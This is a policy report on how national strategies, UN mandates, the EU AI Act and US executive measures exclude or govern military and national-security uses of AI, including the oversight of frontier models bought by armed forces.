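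A strategy can also give the defence ministry a task without revealing anything sensitive. For example, an adversary would learn almost nothing from an instruction to share test results with civilian agencies. Secrecy therefore explains why strategies leave out military details better than it explains why they give defence ministries no tasks.

Some governments may have little to hide. For a 2025 report, the UN secretary-general asked states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and 31 member states replied. A year earlier, 73 states had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or are better able to address them. If so, many governments hadn't yet decided what they thought about the rest of military AI, and such governments will probably leave it out of their strategies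 whether or not they have secrets.

Many governments wrote their first AI strategies around 2018, and some may have left defence out to keep the support of the public and of researchers. In 2017, the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its long-standing opposition to military research. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. Some research funders also restrict their money to civilian work.

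Resistance in the industry has since weakened. In January 2024, as Csernatoni notes, OpenAI removed an explicit ban on military uses from its usage rules. If the reluctance of researchers and companies had kept defence out, later strategies should cover it more fully. But while Canada and South Korea have moved towards covering it, Britain has moved away. No government in the eleven-country comparison appears to have given public opinion as its reason, so this is the least well supported of the six explanations.

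### The two tracks at the United Nations

International bodies leave out military AI partly because rival states find it easier to agree on everything else. The UN handles civilian and military AI separately, and states have written that division into the mandates for both.

The civilian mandate is in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually cited as resolution 79/325. It created two bodies:

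- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They are to publish one report a year summarising research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without prescribing policy.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

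The resolution limits the activities of the panel and the dialogue to the "non-military domain", so neither deals with military AI. Negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" only described the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that had promised the two bodies. The third draft excluded the development and use of military AI from the resolution's scope. The fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do, and the Assembly kept that wording. Somebody evidently wanted a firmer limit, but the drafts don't show which states asked for it or why. They may have wanted to protect their armed forces from scrutiny, or just to avoid duplicating the military talks.

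The limit appears in the preamble but not in the numbered paragraphs that give the panel its tasks, so the panel might have some room to describe a weakness in a model that armies also use. It would have much more trouble discussing what that weakness could do on a battlefield.

The military mandate has a matching limit. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (resolution 79/239, 2024) "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". It covers the whole life cycle of AI "applied in the military domain", from before the design stage through procurement to decommissioning. That clearly includes a targeting system built to an army's order. It's less clear whether it includes the design of a Mistral language model, which begins as a commercial product and reaches the army later. The design is an early stage in the life of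 a military capability, but it also took place in the civilian domain.

Resolution 79/239 led to the secretary-general's report on military AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly then decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to companies and researchers as well as states. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported in October that the UN was launching a further effort.

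Autonomous weapons have their own forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its group of governmental experts has worked since 2017 on weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence*, point out that not all military AI fits this category, and that such weapons don't necessarily use AI. A language model that summarises field reports for a headquarters is outside the group's subject, even if an officer later picks a target based on the summary.

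The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) outside the UN, with the first in The Hague in February 2023. That summit issued a "Call to Action", and the second, in Seoul in 2024, issued a "Blueprint for Action". The organisers moved the third, in A Coruña, Spain, from September 2025 to February 2026. Each state chooses whether to endorse the documents, so no state can veto them, but they are not binding. The United States used the first summit to launch its own political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed.

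REAIM probably comes closest to bridging the two tracks, because it brings in the companies that make the technology. UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina attended all five regional consultations before the A Coruña summit. She reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that participants in every region recognised companies' decisive part in shaping military AI through design choices, data practices, testing and maintenance. But REAIM treats these companies as suppliers to armed forces. Its future is also uncertain, since many states said they preferred UN forums for talks between governments. The Latin American and Caribbean consultation also widened the scope of "military" to include policing and border security, because these are pressing concerns in the region.

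### What the separation gains and loses

In 2025, leaving out the armed forces seemed to help rivals agree. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on civilian AI, without a vote. That December it adopted the resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6, with the same five and Belarus against. The United States and Russia let the civilian text pass but opposed both military ones, as expected under the consensus explanation.

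But the agreement was fairly shallow. The day before the Global Dialogue was launched in September 2025, the United States argued in the Security Council that global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments. It then stayed away from the launch. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted on another draft about non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. In *Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, a Russian diplomat describes the result as a success won against Western resistance.

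UN members split far more evenly on a draft about civilian AI than on the resolution on military AI. The comparison is rough, because the proposals differed and one vote was in committee. Still, leaving out military use is not enough to make rivals agree.

Because of the separation, no UN body has the job of examining one general-purpose model in both its civilian and military roles. The Paris hospital and the army headquarters, for example, share a model prone to inventing details. The scientific panel could report on the problem in medical summaries, and diplomats at the Geneva exchanges could discuss officers' reliance on summaries. Neither has a mandate to compare the two, for instance to find out whether the precautions that work in the hospital also work under wartime pressure. The Security Council has held debates on AI that covered both kinds of use, but ambassadors don't examine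 models in these debates.

This loss is easy to exaggerate. A fault in a model may be much the same whoever uses it, and diplomats in Geneva can read the UN panel's reports. Armed forces might not have given the panel useful evidence anyway. A defence chapter in a national AI strategy wouldn't have changed either mandate, so the gap does not result from leaving defence out.

### The autonomous-weapons decision of November 2026

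Governments' wish to keep military freedom of action is easiest to see in the UN weapons talks, where they have to say what limits they would accept. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

Delegates gave the group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, expects the group to separate weapons that international humanitarian law forbids from those that states may use within limits. Delegates will decide after the drafting is finished whether the instrument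 will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The experts' previous mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", so moving on to the instrument itself is a modest step forward. But the decision falls short of the treaty negotiations that campaigners wanted, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed the lack of a firm commitment.

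Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) sets out the objections to a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. A government is unlikely to state the freedom-of-action argument more openly. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

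The consensus rule mattered because a few powerful states did not want to commit themselves. The General Assembly, which needs only a majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons despite much the same objections.

The American votes are weaker evidence than they look, though. The December 2025 resolution on military AI did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion, which would hardly have constrained the Pentagon. The United States also opposes UN governance of civilian AI, so some of its opposition is probably to the UN's role in AI generally, not just to limits on its armed forces. It had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, and Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration and rising international tension are among the likely reasons for the switch.

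### Which explanations the evidence supports

The desire for freedom of action explains governments' resistance to binding rules much better than it explains the omission of military AI from their strategies. A strategy doesn't normally bind anybody, so a government can write about military AI at length without promising restraint. The American Action Plan does roughly that. The United States publishes more about AI in its armed forces than any other country, and it is also one of the firmest opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

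Of the six explanations, ownership has the most support for national strategies, despite the Chinese counterexample and the doubt about cause and effect. It accounts for the separate defence documents in Britain and Japan, which secrecy and public hostility to military AI do not easily explain. A seventh explanation, the lack of a settled view on military AI, probably accounts for much of the remaining silence, especially in countries with small armed forces. Internal drafts would be a better test than published texts. If they showed that defence ministries had asked for a chapter and other departments had refused, the omission would look much less like a routine division of labour.

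The EU's lack of legal competence over national security is the best-documented reason for the legal exclusions in Europe, but it isn't wholly separate from governments' desire for freedom of action. The member states wrote the treaties, could amend them by unanimous agreement, and have chosen to keep national security for themselves. So when an EU law exempts the military for lack of competence, the exemption benefits the same governments that withheld the power.

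## How legal exclusions for military AI work

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act is the binding text of the military exclusion, and Recital 24, in the preamble, explains how to read it. Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but a recital can't override one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces both passages on its page *Article 2 Scope*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

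### The exclusion, clause by clause

Article 2(3) has three paragraphs. The first excludes matters outside EU law from the Act and leaves national security to the member states, for the treaty reasons already described. The second contains the main exemption, which covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third exempts systems that never enter the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. An example would be a system that an American company runs in Virginia to analyse satellite images for a European army.

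The most important word in the AI Act's military exclusion is "exclusively". A company that offers one system to both an army and a police force can't rely on the exclusion and has to make the product comply with the Act. The first sentence of Recital 24 omits the word, but *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) still treats it as a condition. It gives the example of a company that sells a system for identifying people at a distance to both police and national security agencies. That company must comply with the Act, but an intelligence agency may still use the product for its own excluded purposes.

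The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a private contractor that flies surveillance drones for the army is exempt. Recital 24 brings a military system into scope when anyone uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes, even temporarily, so the army is not exempt when it uses its drones to look for flood survivors.

Systems can cross the boundary in either direction, with different results:

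- When a military system moves to civilian use, the Act starts to apply, and whoever uses the system for the new purpose has to make sure it complies.
- When a civilian system moves to military use, that use is exempt, whether or not the army modifies the system. The maker keeps its duties for the civilian market.

Some commentators have misread parts of the AI Act's military exclusion. Recital 24 addresses dual-use systems, and the Commission's guidelines use the term, but the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, quoted in Besliu's *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026), thinks the Act doesn't explicitly address them. Armies can buy the same compliant product as civilians, so a separate military version makes sense only if compliance makes the product too expensive or less useful to soldiers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou nevertheless concludes in *The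 AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that companies supplying both markets will have to develop at least two versions, one compliant and one not.

### A vision model changes hands

Suppose a company trains a vision model to detect people and vehicles in army drone footage. It sells the model as software to an army in January 2027, a border police force in March 2028 and a city in 2029.

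While a company is developing software for an army, the EU AI Act wouldn't apply even if the product were civilian, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The sale to the army then falls under the Act's military exclusion, so the company never has duties under the Act for the army's copy. Its obligations come from the contract and any certification the defence ministry requires.

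The ministry can inspect the software, and perhaps state auditors or a parliamentary committee with the right clearances can too, but no civilian AI regulator can. A data protection authority might have jurisdiction if the training footage shows identifiable people in the EU, because a private company would then have processed personal data. On Vogiatzoglou's reading of the case law, the military purpose doesn't automatically exempt that processing from data protection law.

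In 2028 the company offers the border police the same software for spotting people who cross the border between checkpoints. The Act classes this use as "high-risk", which means it is lawful but subject to strict requirements. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 7(d) covers systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people in border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the purpose the provider intends. Adding an officer to check each alert doesn't change the classification. Point 7(d) probably wouldn't cover a version that detected only vehicles.

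Before the sale, the company must manage the software's risks, show that its training data meets quality criteria, write technical documentation, and design the software so that people can oversee it. It must also meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. It then assesses its own compliance, because among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. The border police have duties too, including assessing how the system will affect people's fundamental rights.

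The 2026 amendments postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Governments have a reason to buy before the new date. A border force that bought the software in November 2027 would have until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided nobody significantly changed the design, whereas one that bought a new product a month later would need a compliant system from the start.

Later units of a high-risk system share the delay if one unit of the same design was lawfully sold before the deadline. The company might try to count its January 2027 sale to the army as that earlier sale. This probably wouldn't work, because the software was not a high-risk system under the Act when the army bought it. However, the amending regulation doesn't cover this case. The border police would have to comply by August 2030 either way.

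At this stage, civilian inspectors gain access. Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. For border control, this is the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation through that authority. If the buyer were Frontex, the EU's border agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor would take this role.

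If the drone footage used to train the model is classified, the company may not be allowed to show it to inspectors. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking compliance only when a system enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or what they assumed. In principle, the burden falls on the company, which can't lawfully sell software that it can't document and may have to retrain the model on other footage. But because the company assesses itself, a gap in the records might be found only if an inspector looked for it.

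Compliance is harder if the company never sells to the border police and the army lends them its copy instead. The border police must then make software they didn't build comply with the Act. Under the amended Article 25, an original provider must give a new one the technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But a company that sold only to an army was arguably never a "provider" under the Act, so it may owe the border police nothing. Even an ordinary provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

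In 2029 a city buys the software to count visitors at street markets. Counting people without identifying them doesn't appear to be on the high-risk list, so hardly any of the border requirements apply. As soon as they supply or use the system, the company and the city must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Data protection law covers the footage. The market surveillance authority can check whether the company classified the system correctly, and the data protection authority can inspect what the city records.

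Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk. The market example shows that whether it is high-risk depends on its new use, and that military origin alone does not justify stricter treatment.

Suppose the city later adds face recognition so its police can look for suspects. Searching live footage of public places is banned except in a few situations, such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding someone suspected of certain offences. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. If the police search recordings afterwards, the system is high-risk. Because the city changed the system's purpose, it becomes the provider and takes on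 the duties that the company had at the border.

### A general-purpose model in both markets

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to risk and general-purpose models according to capability. This distinction affects the military exclusion because the military paragraphs of Article 2(3) mention only systems. The research exemptions a few lines later mention both systems and models, so the drafters could have included models in the military exclusion too.

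A company like Mistral keeps its duties as a model maker under the EU AI Act when it sells to an army. Since August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The military exclusion covers only the system built on the model, such as an army's report summariser. A model made only for armies would presumably fall outside the Act too, as a matter beyond EU law, but the text is less clear about models than about systems.

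The Commission's AI Office supervises the models and most systems that their own makers build on them. For those systems, it can enter a company's premises and copy records. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. Such an inquiry could uncover a flaw that an army's copy of the model shares. But the Office has no power to enter a military headquarters and see how officers use the model.

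### What counts as national security

The Act doesn't define national security, so the European Commission borrows a definition from an October 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data for security purposes. The court defined national security as the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", including against terrorism. In later cases it held that road safety and the organisation of the courts don't qualify.

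The court also held that invoking national security doesn't in itself exempt a government from EU law. Work that the state does entirely by itself can fall outside EU law, but the law applies when the state imposes obligations on private companies in a field the EU regulates.

Vogiatzoglou sees Article 2(3) as the governments' response to that ruling. The governments had tried in 2021 to put nearly the same words into a privacy regulation. The phrase about the type of entity extends the exclusion to the private contractors whose involvement had made EU law apply. On this view, the exclusion arguably contradicts the court's case law. Constantino and van der Linden claim only that the treaties didn't require the EU to exempt national security or defence.

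If a case about the AI Act reaches the court, the judges seem more likely to read "exclusively" or "national security" narrowly than to strike the clause down. The 2020 judgment was about the scope of an existing privacy law, and legislators are generally free to regulate less than the treaties allow. Eucrim notes that the Commission already favours a narrow reading.

A narrow reading of the exclusion still needs a boundary between national security and public security, which covers ordinary police work and falls within the Act. The court distinguishes them by how serious the threat is and whether it is present or foreseeable, rather than part of the constant general risk of crime and disorder. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can't apply that test when it puts a product on sale, because a threat can later change from one kind to the other.

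If a government described a border police operation against smugglers as a matter of national security, it might claim the exclusion for software that would otherwise be high-risk. Frontex, the EU's border agency, couldn't do this, because the Commission's guidelines place EU agencies within the Act. Civil society groups fear such claims, particularly in border management. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments invoked national security to shield their use of phone spyware from EU scrutiny.

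There is no ruling on the question yet, and little enforcement that might lead to one. A year after the first bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For now, governments mostly decide for themselves which of their operations count as national security.

### Exclusions elsewhere

Other exclusions use different tests, and the same piece of software could fall inside one set of rules and outside another.

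| Instrument | What it leaves out | What the exclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The purpose, whoever the user is |
| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 3 | "Matters relating to national defence"; states may also leave out activities that protect their national security interests | The subject matter |
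| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 4 | AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security (in translation), as specified by presidential decree | The purpose, and the government's decree |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | AI used as "a component of a National Security System" | The kind of government computer system |

The Council of Europe convention excludes defence entirely, but it lets each state choose whether to apply it to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that the state still respects human rights law and its own democratic institutions. Constantino and van der Linden describe a narrower exemption in a December 2023 draft, which covered only "essential" national security interests. The final text dropped the word "essential". Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify because the European Convention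 on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. European governments remain answerable under that older treaty, however, which limits the damage the exemption does.

Like the EU's law, the South Korean law, in force since January 2026, uses the word "solely", but it refers to both the development and the use of the AI. On a strict reading, a commercial model that the South Korean army adopted later wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because it wasn't developed for defence. The EU law exempts military use even if the AI was developed for another purpose. The presidential decree also gives the South Korean government some control over how far its exemption extends.

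Whether the ordinary American rules for federal agencies apply depends on the computer system rather than the department. By statute, national security systems include those used for intelligence, for command and control of military forces, and as integral parts of weapons. Systems that matter directly to a military mission also count, but routine business applications such as payroll, logistics and personnel management don't qualify on that ground. An unclassified payroll tool at the Pentagon therefore stays under the ordinary federal rules. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) describes separate frameworks for different parts of the defence and intelligence community, so systems outside the ordinary rules aren't necessarily unregulated.

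The American approach is probably better for office work because it settles whether software for screening army recruits has a "military purpose", which the EU's text leaves open. The EU court's ruling on soldiers' working time suggests that routine military administration is not automatically exempt from EU law, but that case was about a different statute.

### Civil rules that reach defence anyway

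Cheverton's paper, published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that armed forces are wrong to think exclusions insulate them from civilian regulation. It describes three routes by which civil rules can affect them:

- Civil rules shape the market. Requirements for general-purpose models affect which models companies offer to anyone, including armies. Limits on police surveillance could make similar tools for counter-terrorism dearer, because companies would sell fewer of them. A competition ruling could even break up a supplier.
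- Courts interpret civil laws in ways that limit what the security services may do, for instance in domestic counter-terrorism. Outside military operations, they may also have to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.
- Compliance adds hidden costs and risks. A company that must meet several conflicting technical standards will pass the expense on to its customers. A public register of AI models might tell an adversary which model a military tool uses.

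The market route is the most convincing. The company in the vision example would have to redesign its software for the border police, and it would have little reason to maintain a separate army version if the new one worked as well. The register is less worrying in the EU, where police and border systems are listed in a restricted section of the database and exclusively military systems don't have to be registered.

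Cheverton predicts these effects, but the paper doesn't measure them. PrimerAI, an AI company that sells to defence customers, sponsored the paper, and Cheverton spent fifteen years at Britain's Ministry of Defence. That background may explain why the paper focuses on the disadvantages for armed forces. Armed forces can also benefit through the same routes, for example from better documentation and testing that civilian customers have already paid for. Cheverton partly accepts this and recommends that defence organisations adopt civilian technical standards, risk-assessment tools and safety tools where they can.

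A strategy that covered defence could help by having the defence ministry take part when civilian officials draft AI rules. Most of the effects Cheverton describes would still occur, but the ministry could object to the harmful ones before the rules became law.

### Whether humanitarian law fills the gap

Recital 24 justifies the military exclusion partly by calling public international law "the more appropriate legal framework". As examples of such law, Constantino and van der Linden list the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their three additional protocols. Among other things, these treaties require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

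The justification for excluding weapons from the AI Act is fairly strong. The Act's high-risk requirements were written for products such as hiring software and border surveillance, and its inspectors have no expertise in judging an attack. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether using a new weapon would break international law.

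The law of war covers some AI development, although critics say it doesn't. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. But the review it requires is much narrower than the AI Act's requirements. The state, not the company, must determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful, and the treaty sets no standards for training data or record-keeping. Governments seldom publish the results of their reviews. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

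Constantino and van der Linden also doubt that humanitarian law deters anyone, because enforcement comes years after a violation, if at all. This is a serious weakness, but extending the AI Act to armies wouldn't obviously fix it. Civilian authorities have been slow to enforce the Act even against companies, and they would find it harder to inspect an army at war.

The critics' argument is stronger for the many military uses of AI that don't involve weapons. The vision software on an unarmed surveillance drone might need a weapons review if it helps to select targets, but probably not if it only watches the fence around a base. The headquarters' report summariser is similarly borderline. Humanitarian law doesn't cover software that screens recruits in peacetime, and if that software counts as having a military purpose, the AI Act doesn't cover the army's use of it either.

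Other rules cover some of what these exclusions leave out. Employment and discrimination law still protects recruits to some extent. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are already "de facto mandatory". The Dutch intelligence services work under a 2017 law that requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden compare these requirements to some of those in the AI Act. But such rules vary by country, and outsiders often can't tell whether anyone follows them. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubts that they are enough for systems that move into civilian use, because military AI keeps changing and would need continuous monitoring.

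There is little evidence that this gap has caused harm. Besliu points to two projects financed by the European Defence Fund: FaRADAI, which received €18 million for AI that can adapt when military data is scarce, and EU-GUARDIAN, which received €13.5 million for handling cyber incidents on military networks. Companies in both projects also develop dual-use products, and no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to the systems after the funding ends. Military software could therefore reach civilian users unnoticed, but these examples don't show that any has. One of the companies, Hensoldt, says its mission computers and military sensors have not gone into civilian use.

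Governments can deal with recruitment software or cameras at a base without amending Article 2(3). A defence ministry can order its staff to buy only products that meet the high-risk requirements, at least for uses with close civilian equivalents. It can also require contractors to keep training records that a civilian regulator could later read, which would have prevented much of the trouble the border police had with the borrowed drone software. A strategy that told the ministry to do both would leave the exclusion intact for weapons.

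## Oversight of frontier models used by armed forces

Several groups may test a frontier model before an officer uses it, but each has incomplete information. The developer tests it first, government specialists may test it before its release, and the armed service that buys it is supposed to test any system it builds on the model.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform. In an arrangement like this, Anthropic can check whether Claude would help someone build a weapon, but it can't easily check how Claude handles classified reports that Anthropic's staff have never seen. Central Command has the reports but probably knows little about how Anthropic trained the model.

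| Stage | Who examines the model | What the public can see | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer, sometimes with a government institute | Results that the developer or institute chooses to publish | Everything they keep back |
| US government review | The National Security Agency and other agencies, if the developer volunteers | The executive order behind the review | The benchmark, the threshold, the detailed framework and the companies taking part |
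| Sale to an armed force | Procurement officials and lawyers | General policy on contract terms | Most contracts, and any changes to the model's safeguards |
| Use on a classified network | The service that uses it | Audits and rough totals | Test results for particular systems |
| After a failure | The service, and perhaps the developer | Usually nothing, unless there is an inquiry or a leak | Whether any civilian body receives a report |

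### The American review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of frontier models, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides this with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
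2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore lead up to a limited release, and the general public may have to wait longer.

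The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security share responsibility for the review. They must consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, but NIST doesn't decide which models are covered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements had given NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The gap in the American review thus differs from the European one because security agencies lead the review and civilian testers have a smaller role.

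The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order doesn't call for tests of whether a model would help make a biological weapon or whether it invents details when it summarises a report, though developers may test for both themselves. An army headquarters that wanted a model to summarise reports reliably would learn little from the NSA's result. A finding that a model can break into networks might even attract some military buyers, who would find useful the same ability that makes the model risky to release.

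The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The order rules out using the review as a mandatory licence. But in the same month the government used other means to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model, so developers may doubt that they can safely decline a review.

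Few people can check how the review works because the government hasn't published the framework. The White House says it finished the text on 1 August, the order's deadline. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, then made a freedom of information request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices to enforce the request, and asked for a preliminary injunction (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The NSA isn't a defendant, although its director decides which models are covered.

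Allen argues that the government is now choosing which companies can release their products. That claim goes well beyond the wording of the order. The best evidence for or against it would be the framework itself, but the text was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. Allen says the framework applies to certain models whose developers keep the code private. If so, an army could download a capable open-weight model that had never been through the review.

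### What changes for a military customer

AI companies normally have a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with a model, but military customers may get different terms. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon calls for models without usage rules that could limit lawful military applications. Such rules are central to its dispute with Anthropic.

Three days after the executive order, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also can't materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, though this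 requirement can be waived for up to a year.

The rule against changes is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a system or altering its behaviour during a military operation. A system that stays the same is also easier to test. But the rule can delay fixes. If the developer discovers that its model sometimes drops the word "not" from long summaries, it can correct the public version that afternoon, while the military copy may have to wait for approval.

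The memorandum also allows agencies to customise commercial models. Customising a model can weaken its safeguards or change its reliability, so pre-release test results may not hold for the version on a classified network. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a military copy refuses the same requests as the public one. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to write standard testing methods for national security AI, but the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate". A classified annex covers more sensitive matters.

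It's also unclear who would receive reports of failures. A policy due by 3 September was to set reporting requirements for AI in national security systems, and the memorandum calls for it to match the civilian rules as far as appropriate. But the memorandum names no civilian regulator to receive incident reports. It defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term anywhere else in the published text. The annex may use it, or the drafters may have cut a passage that did and forgotten to remove the definition.

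The developer might instead report an incident to a civilian body, under the EU's duty to report serious incidents or the duties that California's Senate Bill 53 attaches to "critical safety incidents". But a company that can't see into a classified network will usually learn of a failure only if the customer tells it. The executive order created a clearinghouse through which the government and companies coordinate how they search for software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. This should help with weaknesses that AI finds in other software, but it wasn't designed for a model's own mistakes.

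Privacy campaigners think the safeguards are thin. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. That is somewhat harsh, since the memorandum requires testing and makes commanders accountable for lawful use. The stronger complaint is that the published text makes nobody outside the national security agencies and the White House responsible for checking that these requirements are met.

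### The audit of the Pentagon

The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to the review, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

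The programme is well behind. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives these figures from the audit, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit more fully, has the same ones:

- By February 2026 the CDAO had filled three of ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI Division. Officials thought it unlikely that they would fill the rest during a restructuring.
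- In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished.
- The council that coordinates the work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

The figures come from the CDAO's own officials and records, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the problem. Officials attributed the missed meetings to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting good practices from others while it built its own oversight system.

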